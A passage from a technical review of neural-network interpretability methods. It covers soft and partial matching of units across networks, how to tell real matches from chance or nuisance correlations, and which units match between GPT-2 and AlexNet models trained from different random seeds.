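Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a version of one-to-one matching for layers of different widths. Each layer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its units. A unit may split its weight among several partners, but all of it has to go somewhere. If *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that joins unit *i* in A to unit *j* in B, the constraints are

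$$P_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_A},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_B}$$

and the soft matching score is the highest weighted average correlation that they allow:

$$s(A,B)=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) treats *P* as a set of probabilities, so the score is the expected correlation of a pair of units drawn according to those probabilities.

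When the layers are equally wide, some best solution involves no splitting, and soft matching gives the same score as one-to-one matching. In the example this is again 0.52. To see a split, remove B3. Each unit in A now has a weight of 1/3, and each unit in B has room for 1/2. A1 sends all its weight to B1, which leaves room there for another 1/6. A2 fills that room and sends its remaining 1/6 to B2, where A3 sends its whole 1/3. The score is

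$$\frac{0.90}{3}+\frac{0.85}{6}+\frac{0.30}{6}+\frac{0.40}{3}=0.625$$

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, call soft matching a symmetric generalisation of semi-matching. Soft matching limits how much weight each unit in B receives, which forces A2 to split its weight. Without that limit, every unit in A could send all its weight to its best candidate, which is semi-matching.

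Khosla and Williams also define a distance, using the squared difference between two units' lists of activations as the cost of joining them:

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2}$$

Here **x** and **y** are the lists of activations. If each list has a mean of zero and a length of 1, the squared difference between two units is 2 − 2ρ. The total weight is 1, so *d*² = 2 − 2*s*, and the *P* that gives the smallest distance also gives the highest score. For the original three-by-three matrix, the distance is about 0.98.

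The distance is symmetric because exchanging the networks only swaps the rows and columns of *P*. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Each unit in Z has a fixed weight, so the weight it receives from X equals the weight it sends to Y, and the two plans can be joined into one plan from X to Y. Going through Z can't be shorter than going directly, and a standard result in optimal transport, the theory of moving weight as efficiently as possible, extends this to averages of squared distances.

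An example from Khosla and Williams shows how semi-matching can mislead without these properties. Networks X and Y have three units each, with nothing in common. Network Z has six units, which include a perfect match for every unit in X and Y. The semi-matching score is therefore 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, but 0 from X to Y. (The example scales the activations without subtracting their means, so the scores are cosine similarities rather than correlations.) If these scores measured the similarity of whole networks, X and Y would both be identical to Z yet completely different from each other.

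Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with either network. The three units in Z that match X hold only half of Z's weight, so the other half of X's weight has to go to units it has nothing in common with. The resulting distances of 1 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y and 1.41 from X to Y satisfy the triangle inequality. Semi-matching from Z to X also gives 0.5, so reporting both directions would have exposed the problem. One-to-one matching that leaves out the wider layer's surplus units is no better than semi-matching from the narrower layer, because it gives X and Z a score of 1.

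Duplicates can still lower the score under soft matching when some units have more copies than others. If a layer has two copies of every unit in another layer, each original splits its weight between its copies and the score is 1. But suppose A has two uncorrelated units, *f* and *g*, and B has two copies of *f* and one of *g*. Unit *g* has a weight of 1/2, but its copy can take only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 goes to a copy of *f*. The score falls to 0.83, even though every unit in either network has a perfect counterpart in the other. This is reasonable if the number of units devoted to a feature should count in the comparison, but misleading if the question is only whether both networks have the feature.

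Some later papers calculate the score differently. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses *P* to mix A's units into a prediction of each unit in B, then averages the correlations between predictions and actual activations. This score equals *s* when *P* doesn't split any units, but it can be much higher otherwise. For example, if two uncorrelated units each have a correlation of 0.6 with a target, the average of their correlations is 0.6, but their sum has a correlation of 0.85 with the target. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) also matches the layers softly, which helps when networks differ in depth.

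### Letting units stay unmatched

Soft matching must match every unit, including noisy or inactive ones. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) relaxed this requirement in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. In their version, each unit may use at most its usual weight, and the total matched weight is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1.

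In the original three-by-three example, a fraction of 1/3 keeps only A1–B1, with a correlation of 0.90. A fraction of 2/3 keeps A1–B1 and A3–B2, the same pairs as mutual nearest neighbours, with an average correlation of 0.65. A fraction of 1 gives ordinary soft matching, with an average of 0.52. The 2/3 fraction leaves out A2 even though its correlation with B1 is 0.85, so an unmatched unit may still be a duplicate.

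To choose the fraction, Kapoor and colleagues calculate the matching cost over a range of values and look for the sharpest bend in the curve. In one simulation, the two networks had 120 and 190 units, with 100 signal units in each and the rest noise. The method chose a fraction of 0.47, slightly below 0.53, the most that the 100 true pairs could account for. They warn that the chosen value may mean little when the curve has no clear bend. In that case, it is safer to report results for several fractions.

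Another simulation compared two models with a reference network of 100 units. One model contained all 100 signals plus 60 noise units, and the other had 100 units, 80 of which matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching gave the model with 80 matches the higher score (0.415 to 0.339), while partial matching gave the higher score to the model with all 100 (0.715 to 0.645). Kapoor and colleagues regard the partial matching result as correct, and for brain recordings with faulty channels it probably is. In a trained network, however, the extra 60 units might do something useful that the reference network doesn't do, and ignoring them would then hide a real difference.

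Kapoor and colleagues tested partial matching on brain scans, where the visual area of each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) is known. They took two areas at a time, matched the voxels of one person to those of another, and measured how many matches joined voxels from the same area. Partial matching was more precise than ordinary soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas, but the gain was at most about one percentage point in ten of them. The largest gain, from 0.833 to 0.971, came from keeping only 42% of the voxels. Discarding voxels with unreliable responses before ordinary soft matching did better than partial matching for eight of the 15 pairs at the stricter of two cut-offs, though it also discarded more voxels in those eight. If bad units can be identified independently, removing them before ordinary soft matching may therefore work as well as partial matching.

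Partial matching also does not satisfy the triangle inequality. With a fraction of 1/2, X and Y in the earlier example would again both match Z perfectly but still have nothing in common with each other. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend partial matching for comparisons rather than as a strict distance, and mention a newer partial variant that satisfies the inequality.

### Cost on large networks

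Semi-matching and mutual nearest neighbours take little extra computation or memory once the correlations are available. A program only has to keep the largest entry so far in each row and column, so it never has to store the whole correlation matrix. One-to-one and soft matching need access to all the entries, because changing one pair can affect many others. For two copies of GPT-2 medium, the full matrix takes up about 39 gigabytes.

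The running time also grows faster. Khosla and Williams solve the soft matching problem with the network simplex algorithm, which they say takes time of order *n*³ log *n*, slightly more than the *n*³ of a good assignment algorithm. *n*³ is about 69 billion for a layer of 4,096 units and about 950 trillion for all 98,304 MLP units of GPT-2 medium at once. Matching the 24 layers one by one reduces the total by a factor of 576, but it rules out partners at different depths.

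Partial matching takes about as much computation as soft matching for each fraction tried. Kapoor and colleagues compared it with a brute-force method that removes one unit at a time and repeats the soft matching after each removal. On two image classifiers trained from different random starts, both methods selected subsets with nearly the same alignment scores. Partial matching needed only one optimisation for a subset of a given size, so it finds the best- or worst-matched tenth of a layer much faster.

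### Which rule suits which question

Semi-matching from A to B is suited to finding out whether a particular unit in A has a counterpart in B, because the answer shouldn't depend on whether another unit in A has the same counterpart. It also suits measuring how much of A's unit-level structure recurs in B, as long as the direction is stated and B isn't so wide that it contains a match for almost anything.

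One-to-one matching is the right choice when the result has to be a reordering, for instance to permute one network's weights to fit another. Kutomanov lists model merging, which combines networks into one, as one use of this pairing. A merged layer needs a place for every unit, so A2 has to be paired even if its partner is poor. That poor partner is misleading when the goal is to judge whether A2's feature exists in B.

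Mutual nearest neighbours with a minimum correlation are usually enough to produce a short list of pairs to inspect by hand. The semi-matching scores of units missing from the list should be checked before those units are called specific to one network.

Soft matching is better for comparing whole layers of different widths, particularly when the distances will be used to place many networks in a common space or to cluster them. Partial matching suits layers where some units are known to be noise, or studies of only the best-matched part of a layer. Its score should be reported with the fraction of units matched, since a high correlation over a tenth of the units is a very different result from one over nearly all of them.

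## Telling a real match from chance and from shared nuisance signals

Semi-matching assigns every unit a partner, even when the two networks have nothing in common, so a correlation of 0.4 is little evidence of a real match on its own. The best of many candidates may reach 0.4 by chance, or both units may track something trivial, such as position in the text.

### The bias of a maximum

Suppose we measure the correlation between a unit and one unrelated candidate on *n* independent inputs. The result varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so with 100 inputs a correlation of 0.1 is nothing unusual. But the maximum-correlation score keeps the luckiest of *J* candidates. The chance that a normally distributed number lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as e to the power −*z*²/2. Among *J* candidates, about *J* times that many lie beyond *z*.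 Setting this number to 1 gives *z* = √(2 ln *J*), and the largest chance correlation is roughly

$$\rho_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln J}{n}}$$

| Independent inputs | 96 candidates | 4,096 candidates | 98,304 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

These values are slightly too high. For normally distributed activations, 98,304 candidates and 100 inputs, the typical chance maximum is closer to 0.42. The maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Going from 96 candidates to 98,304 raises it by about 60%, while using a tenth of the inputs triples it. Searching for the largest absolute correlation has about the same effect as doubling the number of candidates, which raises the maximum by only 3% at *J* = 98,304.

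The formula fails for very small samples. With ten inputs and 98,304 candidates, it gives a maximum correlation of 1.5, which is impossible. The true maximum is close to 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) describes the same problem in statistics, where irrelevant variables can correlate almost perfectly with an outcome if there are enough of them and the sample size stays fixed. The bias is even larger when the search covers weighted combinations of several candidates, a case that *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) analyses.

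For the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, the formula gives only 0.0005 as the largest correlation expected by chance. If tokens were independent samples, chance matches would not be a concern with that much data.

### Why the effective sample is smaller

Many units have similar activations on neighbouring tokens, because those tokens come from the same sentence and document. For example, a unit that responds to medical text may keep roughly the same activation throughout a passage of 512 tokens, so each passage provides about one independent sample. A dataset of 51,200 tokens contains only 100 such passages, and the chance maximum for slow-changing units is about 0.48, rather than the 0.02 it would be if the tokens were independent. With 100 million tokens there are about 195,000 passages, and the chance maximum is 0.01.

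Most units fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between a unit's activation at one token and its activation *k* tokens later is *a* to the power *k*, and the same holds for the candidate, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}$$

For *a* = 0.99, the effective sample is about a hundredth of the token count. With pictures, the effective sample is also smaller than the number of values, because neighbouring positions often look alike. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the 151 million values per first-layer channel come from 50,000 pictures.

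Rare, large activations are a more serious problem. Suppose a unit is nearly constant across 100,000 inputs except for one enormous activation, and each of 98,304 unrelated candidates has the same pattern, with its large activation at a random input. There is about a 63% chance that at least one candidate has its large activation on the same input as the unit, and that candidate's correlation with the unit will be close to 1. The formula gives 0.015. It fails because the correlation depends almost entirely on one input, however many others the sample contains.

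The problem arises when both the unit and its candidates have such extremes. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) derives a formula for the distribution of the largest chance correlation between one variable and many independent, normally distributed ones. The formula holds whatever the distribution of the first variable. But the units of most interest in matching studies are far from normal. Gurnee and colleagues found that the values of universal units before the activation function are usually negative and occasionally very positive, while those of other units look approximately normal. The formula is therefore least reliable for the units a matching study is most likely to report, and measured baselines are a better guide.

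### Randomly mixed directions

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether single units match better than arbitrary directions of the same layers. They took the activations of all the units in a layer and multiplied them by a square matrix of random, normally distributed numbers. Each row of the result is a random mixture of every unit in the layer. They treated these mixtures as candidates, in the same number as the real units, and found the largest correlation with each unit of the reference network. The excess correlation of unit *i* in network *a* is

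$$E_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\big(u_{im}-r_{im}\big),\qquad u_{im}=\max_j\,\rho(x_i,y_{mj}),\qquad r_{im}=\max_k\,\rho(x_i,z_{mk})$$

Here *K* is the number of comparison networks, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the activations of unit *i*, *y*<sub>mj</sub> is the activations of unit *j* in network *m*, and *z*<sub>mk</sub> is the values of that network's random mixture *k*. The best correlation with a real unit is *u*, and the best correlation with a mixture is *r*. For example, suppose a unit's best correlations with real units in four networks are 0.81, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.72, and its best correlations with mixtures are 0.22, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.19. The differences are 0.59, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.53, which average 0.57, so the unit counts as universal at a threshold of 0.5.

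Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and one is a perfect copy of unit *i*. The copy contributes very little to a random mixture of all 4,096 units, so even the best of 4,096 such mixtures has a correlation of only about 0.06 with unit *i*. Subtracting this baseline from the copy's correlation of 1 leaves an excess correlation of about 0.94.

Suppose instead that one common signal accounts for 30% of the variance of every unit in both networks, and the rest of each unit's variance is unique to that unit. Any two units from different networks then have a correlation of 0.3. But some random mixtures add up the common signal while the unique parts partly cancel out, and the best of these mixtures has a correlation of about 0.5 with unit *i*. The excess correlation is therefore about 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Subtracting the baseline thus removes the effect of signals that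 are spread across a layer, as well as the advantage of searching many candidates.

The random-mixture baseline does not correct for a nuisance signal confined to a few units. If each network has one unit that only tracks position in the text, the two units match almost perfectly, but random mixtures dilute the signal, so the pair gets a high excess correlation. The baseline also does little to detect accidental matches between extreme values. A mixture of thousands of units has a more nearly normal distribution than a unit that rarely fires, so it seldom has a single very large value that could coincide with another.

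### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

Dravid and colleagues tested whether matches appear without training by running their mutual-nearest-neighbour matching on randomly initialised language and vision models, with three seeds for each size. They found few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. The matches between trained models are therefore unlikely to be explained by the architecture, the initialisation or the larger number of candidate units in big models.

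An untrained baseline can undercount accidental matches, though, because units in untrained networks mix inputs at random and are less likely to have the rare, strong activations that produce such matches. Dravid and colleagues therefore also used a baseline that keeps the trained activations. They randomly reordered one model's input positions before computing the correlations. Each unit kept the same activations, including the extreme ones, but its activation on one token was now paired with the other model's activation on an unrelated token. The number of pairs fell to roughly 20–100.

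This number would be hard to predict from theory. In a square matrix of independent random numbers, about half of the rows have a mutual nearest neighbour, so two networks of 40,000 units would have some 20,000 accidental pairs. The count after shuffling was far lower, probably because units within a trained network are not independent. A few units in one network can then be the best match for many units in the other, but each can form only one mutual pair. Since the number of accidental pairs depends so much on the networks, each study has to measure it.

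Shuffling single tokens also breaks up the runs of similar activations within a passage. This gives the shuffled data a larger effective sample than the real data, so the baseline is too low for units that change slowly. One remedy is to shuffle whole passages and keep the order of the tokens inside them. The tenth token of one passage is then paired with the tenth token of another, so two units that match only because both track position will stay correlated, while units that match because of the content will not.

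### Repeating the estimate on held-out data

A simpler check for chance matches is to choose each unit's partner on one part of the data and measure their correlation on another. With 1,000 independent inputs and 98,304 unrelated candidates, the chosen partner has a correlation of about 0.15 on the first part. On a second part of the same size, the correlation will usually be within 0.03 of zero. A genuine match with a correlation of 0.8 will have similar values on both parts. De Varda and colleagues used held-out sentences this way to compare residual coordinates.

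The two parts should contain different documents. Assigning a random half of the tokens to each part puts neighbouring tokens in both, so a chance correlation in one document can appear to replicate.

Another check is whether different amounts of data produce the same pairs. Dravid and colleagues varied the sample from 1,000 to 100 million tokens for one pair of models with roughly seven billion parameters each. At each sample size, they measured how many pairs agreed with those found at the next smaller size. Agreement rose with the number of tokens, and they used 10 million for their main comparisons to balance stability against computation. For one pair of vision models, the pairs had nearly stopped changing by 50,000 images.

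Testing on held-out data won't reveal a nuisance signal that occurs in every document. For example, two units that both track position will match just as well on new text.

### What a threshold of 0.5 means

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a unit universal. The choice greatly affects the count. In the GPT-2 models of Nandan and colleagues, the share of universal units at the last checkpoint fell from 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 to 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

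A theoretical model from Dravid and colleagues gives one way to interpret a correlation of 0.5. In it, each of two matched units combines a shared feature with interference that is unrelated between the networks. If *s* is the variance from the shared feature divided by the variance from everything else in the first unit, and *s′* is the same ratio in the second, their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

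When both ratios are 1, the shared feature accounts for half of each unit's variance and the correlation is 0.5. This value has some appeal as a boundary when the ratios are equal, because above it no other feature can account for as much of either unit. With unequal ratios, the correlation can exceed 0.5 even though something else dominates one of the units. For example, it is 0.52 if the shared feature accounts for 90% of one unit's variance and 30% of the other's.

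This reasoning also applies to the raw correlation, whereas the usual threshold applies to the excess over the baseline. A unit with a raw score of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.45 fails the threshold, while one with 0.6 and 0.05 passes. Using the excess may be sensible for measuring how much the unit axes matter, but it is a poor measure of how alike two units are.

Averaging excess correlations over networks can let a unit pass the threshold even if it has good counterparts in only some of them. For example, values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.15 and 0.15 average 0.525. Nandan and colleagues avoid this by applying the threshold to each comparison network separately, but then a unit may be universal with respect to one network and not another.

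### Real correlations that mislead

Two units can be correlated even though they respond to different content, and more data won't remove the correlation. Position in the text is a common cause. Suppose 60% of each unit's variance comes from the same trend over position, while the rest reflects grammar in one unit and subject matter in the other. Their correlation is 0.6, but it would fall to zero if we first subtracted each unit's average activation at each position.

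Whether position counts as a nuisance depends on what the match is meant to show. Gurnee and colleagues found universal units whose activations depend on absolute position, mostly in the first three layers. If two networks both have such units, that is a real similarity, but the high correlation between the units is not evidence that they respond to the same words or topics.

The token that marks the beginning of a text can have an even larger effect. In passages of 512 tokens, it makes up 0.2% of the data. If two units have unrelated activations with a standard deviation of 1 on all other tokens, but both reach 50 on this one, their correlation is 0.83. Gurnee and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence tokens, padding and line breaks from their correlations. They still mention 105 units for the beginning of the sequence among the universal units that seemed to be duplicates, and these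 must have matched on their activations at other tokens. In vision models, Dravid and colleagues dropped tokens that don't correspond to any place in the picture.

Other extreme values are harder to exclude because their locations aren't known in advance. If two unrelated units both reach 100 standard deviations above their usual level on the same token out of 10,000, that token alone raises their correlation from about zero to 0.5. One can recompute the correlation with the few largest values removed or capped and see whether the units still match. Correlating ranks instead of activations also limits the effect of extremes, but for units that are nearly always inactive it gives too much weight to tiny differences near zero.

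For units that almost never fire, the number of different documents on which they fire is a better measure of the strength of the evidence for a match than the number of tokens. For example, one unit might respond to Finnish and another to weather reports, in a dataset whose only Finnish page is also its only weather report. Both units would fire on that page, perhaps on the same hundred tokens, and their correlation would be close to 1. Removing a few extreme values wouldn't help, because all the evidence comes from one page. A second Finnish page, about cooking, would distinguish the units because only the Finnish unit would fire on it.

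### Polysemantic units with different rare features

Two units can share their most common feature and differ on everything else. Suppose that, out of 100,000 inputs, both fire on the same 1,000, which all contain the word "bank". The first unit also fires on 10 inputs with chess notation, and the second on 10 inputs with cooking recipes. Each unit's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

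Each fires on 1,010 inputs, or 1.01% of the data, and they fire together on 1%. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho=\frac{0.01-0.0101^2}{0.0101\,(1-0.0101)}\approx 0.99$$

Two units can correlate highly even though none of their rare features agree, because those features appear in too little of the data to affect the score much. On a different dataset, the same units can look unrelated. Suppose both units respond to "bank", but one also responds to chess notation and the other to recipes. If 10,000 inputs include 10 with "bank", 500 with chess notation and 500 with recipes, the correlation is −0.03.

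The correlation of 0.99 also depends on how strongly the units fire. If chess and recipes produce activations of 10 instead of 1, the correlation on the original 100,000 inputs drops to 0.50. A high score on broad data therefore rules out strong and frequent disagreements, but weak or rare ones can remain.

Something like this may happen in real networks. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of units in the same network that seemed to respond to the same thing, and suggested that such units might share common features but differ in rarer ones. They compared the weights and found very few literal duplicates. They regard this as evidence for the idea, but it fits equally well with another of their suggestions, that several units compute the same feature with independent errors and the network benefits from combining their outputs.

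The most direct way to find such differences is to look for inputs on which the two units' activations differ. In the example, 1,020 inputs activate at least one of the units, and 20 of these activate only one. A list of the inputs with the strongest joint activation would contain only "bank", while a list of those with the largest differences between standardised activations would show the chess and the recipes.

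### Dependence on the dataset

An older experiment shows that one dataset can easily give the wrong idea of a unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked for the sentences that activated each unit most. BERT is a transformer language model that Google introduced in 2018. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top sentences were about historical events introduced by a date. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

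Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look at the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen units, with each set drawn from one of four datasets. Both people found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets. They both found one in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and a unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

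Part of their explanation is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Sentences close together in that space tend to have similar meanings, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences, but the same direction leads to a different cluster in each dataset. The annotators' readiness to see patterns probably added to the effect.

The result doesn't carry over directly to matching MLP units. The "neurons" were 768 residual-stream coordinates from BERT's final layer, read at a marker that summarises the whole sentence, so random directions unsurprisingly behaved the same way. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its units are less likely to mislead because they were chosen for predicting a particular next token, and especially because their top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. It accepts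 that the problem could still occur if a unit's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

A matched pair may be correlated on the sampled datasets and nowhere else. Mixing many kinds of text reduces this risk, but it can also create correlations. Suppose half the tokens come from computer code and half from novels, and two units are both more active on code by two standard deviations. Even if the units are uncorrelated within each kind of text, their correlation over the whole mixture is 0.5 because both are more active on code. Computing the correlation separately for each kind of text would reveal this.

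Few studies directly test whether matches hold when the inputs change. Dravid and colleagues compared two image models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real pictures and once on pictures generated by a diffusion model. With 25,000 to 50,000 pictures, the generated ones gave about 93% as many pairs as the real ones, and about 80% of all the distinct pairs found appeared in both sets. If the real pictures gave 100 pairs, the generated ones would give 93, and about 86 pairs would appear in both sets.

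That is encouraging, but the change was fairly mild because a good image generator imitates real pictures. Also, about one pair in seven appeared on real pictures but not on generated ones. Replacing novels with code, or English with another language, would be a much harder test for language models.

### What a study should report

A reader can judge a set of matches more easily if the study gives:

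- the source of the inputs, the number of tokens or pictures, the number of separate documents, and any positions it left out;
- the number of candidates per unit, the pairing rule, and whether it used signed or absolute correlations;
- the distributions of raw scores and baseline scores, with counts at several thresholds;
- the results with shuffled inputs as well as with random mixtures, since they test different explanations;
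- the correlation of each chosen pair on documents that played no part in choosing it, and on each kind of input separately;
- for any pair it discusses individually, the number of documents on which the units fire, the correlation without position effects and extreme values, and some inputs on which the two units disagree.

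## What matches when only the random seed differs

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. Two networks that differ only in their seed share an architecture and training data, so their units are the most likely to match. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared such networks, treating a new seed as the smallest possible change, to get a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

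### Four image classifiers

Li and colleagues based their networks on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The original design split some layers into two halves to fit on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping of units would come from training. They trained four networks on ImageNet, which ranked the correct class first for 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation pictures, so any internal differences between the networks hardly affect their accuracy.

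The unit-by-unit results come from one pair of networks. The table shows the share of units in the first network that have no match with a correlation above 0.5 in the same layer of the second. The last column is calculated from the layer widths.

| Convolutional layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Units with a match (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
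| 4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

Li and colleagues describe the first and fifth layers as the best matched, with worse matches in between. At the 0.5 threshold, however, the second layer is far better matched than the fifth, which is better matched only than the fourth. It is also unclear from their wording whether these figures come from semi-matching or one-to-one matching. If they come from one-to-one matching, some of the unmatched units may have had a good partner that was assigned to a near-duplicate instead.

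Under semi-matching, the correlations in the first layer range from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. For the eight best pairs, the image patches that activate the two units most look almost the same. Li and colleagues concluded that the units at the bottom of the range are specific to one network, and that the features they detect are "rare and not always learned". They add that the other network may still have such a feature, but spread across several units. When they grouped similar units from both networks, for example, one group had four units from the first network and three from the second that detect green objects. They could also predict many first- and second-layer units fairly well from a handful of units in the other network.

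Even a correlation of 0.3 is well above chance. With 96 candidates and 50,000 pictures, sampling noise would produce a best match of only about 0.01, if each picture counts as one independent input. The worst-matched units must therefore share something with their partners, but it could be as simple as responding more to high-contrast parts of a picture than to plain sky. Li and colleagues did not use a random-mixture baseline, which would help separate such broad signals from real counterparts.

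Units that detect similar things can also differ greatly in average activation. The most active second-layer unit in the first network responds to horizontal lines and has an average activation of 121.8. Similar units in two of the other networks average 27.2 and 26.9, and the remaining network has no such unit among its eight most active. Correlation is unaffected by these differences in scale. But when Li and colleagues sorted each layer's units by average activation, the curves were nearly the same for all four networks. Training seems to produce a similar spread of average activations each time but assign them to different features.

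### Five seeds of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues studied five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, from a public replication of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI. In each case they took one network as the reference and used 100 million tokens to search all MLP layers of the others for matches. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation, which is its score minus the random-mixture baseline, averaged more than 0.5.

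| Model | Layers | MLP units | Universal units | Number (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,534 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% | 464 |

The figure of 1,253 units for GPT-2 medium is an exact count, which is 1.27%, but the paper also gives 1.23%, which would be about 1,209 units. The version that Gurnee and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024 repeats both 1,253 and 1.23%. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

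GPT-2 small has more universal units than GPT-2 medium, although it has little more than a third as many units in total. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal units may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many layers and MLP units as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its universal units. The two models differ in their training text, position encoding, and use of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some signals during training. Any of these differences could matter, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

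The two versions of the paper also draw different conclusions from the same percentages. In the January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues call these percentages further evidence that individual units are the wrong level at which to explain most of what a network does. The journal version omits that claim and states only that about 1–5% of units pass "a certain threshold of universality". The more cautious wording seems right, since a different threshold would have given a different percentage.

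### What universal units look like

Universal units differ from other units in the same layer in both their weights and their activations. They tend to have large weights, which suggests that they are useful. These models were trained with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so a large weight has to reduce the model's errors enough to offset the penalty. Large weights are weak evidence of an interesting role, though. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the units with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium just responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text.

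Universal units also have strongly negative biases, so they stay inactive unless the input is strong enough to overcome the bias. The resulting pattern appears in their skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and their kurtosis, which measures how much of its spread comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal units are close to both before the activation function. A unit with a value of 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of 98. Universal units tend towards these higher values.

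The score may exaggerate the difference. Random mixtures can't closely follow a unit that is active only in rare bursts, so such a unit's score stays close to its raw correlation. The score of a unit that follows some signal common to the whole layer falls well below its raw correlation, even if its counterpart matches it equally well.

Units active on most tokens rarely match between seeds. Nearly all of them have incoming and outgoing weights that point in almost opposite directions, and most are in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they can't fully explain.

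A unit that responds to a single feature should activate rarely and strongly, and Gurnee and colleagues offer two reasons why universal units should respond to single features. First, in toy models of superposition, the most important features each get their own unit, and the same features should be important in networks that learn from the same data. Second, two networks are unlikely to combine the same unrelated features in one unit. Suppose each network has a layer of 4,096 units and there are 10,000 possible features. If each unit takes one feature at random, without repeats within a network, a feature that has a unit in one network has a 41% chance of having one in the other. If each unit takes three features at random, the chance that some unit in the other network has the same three as a given unit is about one in 40 million.

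That calculation requires exact agreement, but two units can correlate highly even if they share only their dominant feature. Universal units are therefore more likely than others to have one dominant feature, though some could also respond to other features.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a result that supports the first argument under much stricter conditions. They consider a classifier whose data come from hidden variables, such as the strengths of different features in a picture. They assume that these variables follow a particular sparse, non-negative distribution, that the layer has exactly as many units as there are variables, that its activations can't be negative, and that training favours small activations. Under these conditions, each unit in the best solution is a positive multiple of one variable, so the units of any two networks that reach this solution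 must match one to one with correlations of 1. In simulations with ten seeds, ReLU networks approached this solution slowly, while the same networks without the ReLU continued to mix the variables.

Zhou and Klindt prove that when there are fewer units than variables, the best solution generally isn't even a linear function of the variables. If language models store more features than they have units, they are closer to this case, and it would not be surprising that only a small share of their units match.

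### Families of universal units

To find out what the universal units respond to, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun, and measures how much of the variation in a unit's activations the label explains:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

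Here **v** is the list of activations, *y* is the label, β is the share of tokens labelled yes, and σ² is the variance. Suppose two of ten tokens are commas, and a unit has activations of 4 and 6 on the commas and 0 on the other eight tokens. The overall variance is 4.2. The variance is 1 among the commas and 0 among the rest, which averages to 0.2 when weighted by each group's share of the tokens. The label "comma" therefore explains 1 − 0.2/4.2, or about 95%, of the variation.

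| Family | What activates the unit | Examples | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | "on", "an" | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | 18 of the 26 letters | A subclass of unigram units |
| Previous token | The token before the current one | A comma came just before | Mostly the fifth to seventh layers |
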